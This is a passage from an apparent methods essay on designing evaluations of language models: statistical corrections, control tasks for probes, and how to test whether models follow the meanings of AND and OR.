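Running many comparisons also produces some false positives. Seven edits on ten models make 70 tests, and if no edit had any effect, three or four would still be significant at the usual 5% level. In *evalci*, a software library for such analyses, Chandrahas (2026) re-examined a ranking of nine models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. After a correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

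### Controls for measurements inside the model

With an open model, the experimenter can also train a probe on its internal states. A successful probe may have learned the task itself, without the model having worked anything out. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) to detect this. In a control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

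selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like natural language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it a single label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label.

The standard control for a probe, which gives each word a fixed random label, doesn't work for AND and OR. With only two words, the random labels either put both in the same class or reproduce the original task, perhaps with the labels reversed. A probe that can tell the words apart will do perfectly on both the original task and the control. Its selectivity, the difference in accuracy between the two, will then be zero regardless of how well the model represents the words' meaning. The probe should therefore predict something that depends on the facts as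 well as the connective, such as whether the rule applies.

A test of meaning needs a separate control for position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a chain of thought would work when patched into another run. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting how early a state came. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept the link between label and position but removed any link between label and content. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. An experiment on connectives could use the same control.

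Changing the meaning that the probe has to recover would suit a test of connectives even better. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) studied a model trained on programs that steer a robot. Some probes had to recover the robot's state under the commands' real meanings, and others under reassigned meanings, in which "turn right" might move the robot forward. If the model had stored only the program's text, and the probes had computed the robot's state from it, the probes should have done about equally well with either set of meanings. They did worse with the reassigned meanings, which suggests that the model represented the robot's state.

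For connectives, one probe could predict whether a rule applies under the usual meanings of AND and OR, and a second could predict whether it applies with the meanings swapped. The first should do better on an ordinary prompt. If the prompt swaps the definitions, the second should do better if the model follows them, but under the association hypothesis the first should still do better.

### Choosing problems, wording and models

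Public benchmarks are a poor source of problems because a model may have memorized the answers. A script can generate new alarm problems, but it may repeat one many times with different names. Bao and colleagues' generator discards programs that have the same structure as an earlier one, and checks that the answer can't be guessed from the wording. Thimmaiah and colleagues took their human-written programs from public coding problems but replaced meaningful variable names with random strings, which makes recall harder.

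A perfect score is a problem when an experiment is looking for improvement. Goodarzi and colleagues left a task out of their main results table because the model already scored 100%, so no choice of name could raise its score. In the design with 200 problems, a perfect score on the originals is useful because it leaves the most room for the score to fall after an edit. If a model also scores 100% after every edit, it has followed the prompt's meaning at that level of difficulty, and the experimenter can chain several rules together to test whether it still does so on harder problems. Longer chains should add only connectives, because extra arithmetic or vocabulary would make the problems harder for other reasons.

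Some edits produce sentences that nobody would write. For example, "The game is a board game or has dice" is odd if the original used "and" to describe one particular game, and a model that treats "or" as a mistake there may be guessing sensibly. People should therefore rate how natural a sample of the sentences sounds and answer the problems themselves. If a third of them disagree with the solver about a sentence with "or", the solver's answer is a poor standard for judging a model. Rules with conditions are safer to edit than descriptions because either connective usually makes sense in them.

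Wording and order can affect the results even when the logic is clear. The first condition should be true in half of the problems and the second in the other half. Otherwise, a model that looked only at the alarm would appear to follow OR. The order of the facts, the order of the answer options and the template should also vary. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open models and found that small changes to prompts had less effect when the model was larger, when it had additional training on examples, and when the prompt was few-shot. So a lower flip rate with eight demonstrations than with none doesn't show that the demonstrations taught the model anything about connectives. The comparison with "gate" has to use the same number of demonstrations.

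Qin and colleagues measured changes in how combinations of input words contribute to a model's output. Hua and colleagues scored models' answers and concluded that modern models are more robust to templates than earlier work suggested. The two results are compatible because a model's internal calculation can change without changing its answer.

Results from one generation of models quickly go out of date. When Thimmaiah and colleagues exchanged the operators, some models failed almost completely and one succeeded almost completely, so testing a single model could have produced either result. The test should cover models of several sizes and release dates, with reasoning switched on and off where possible. Publishing the generator along with the problems would let others test later models on new problems that can't have been in their training data.
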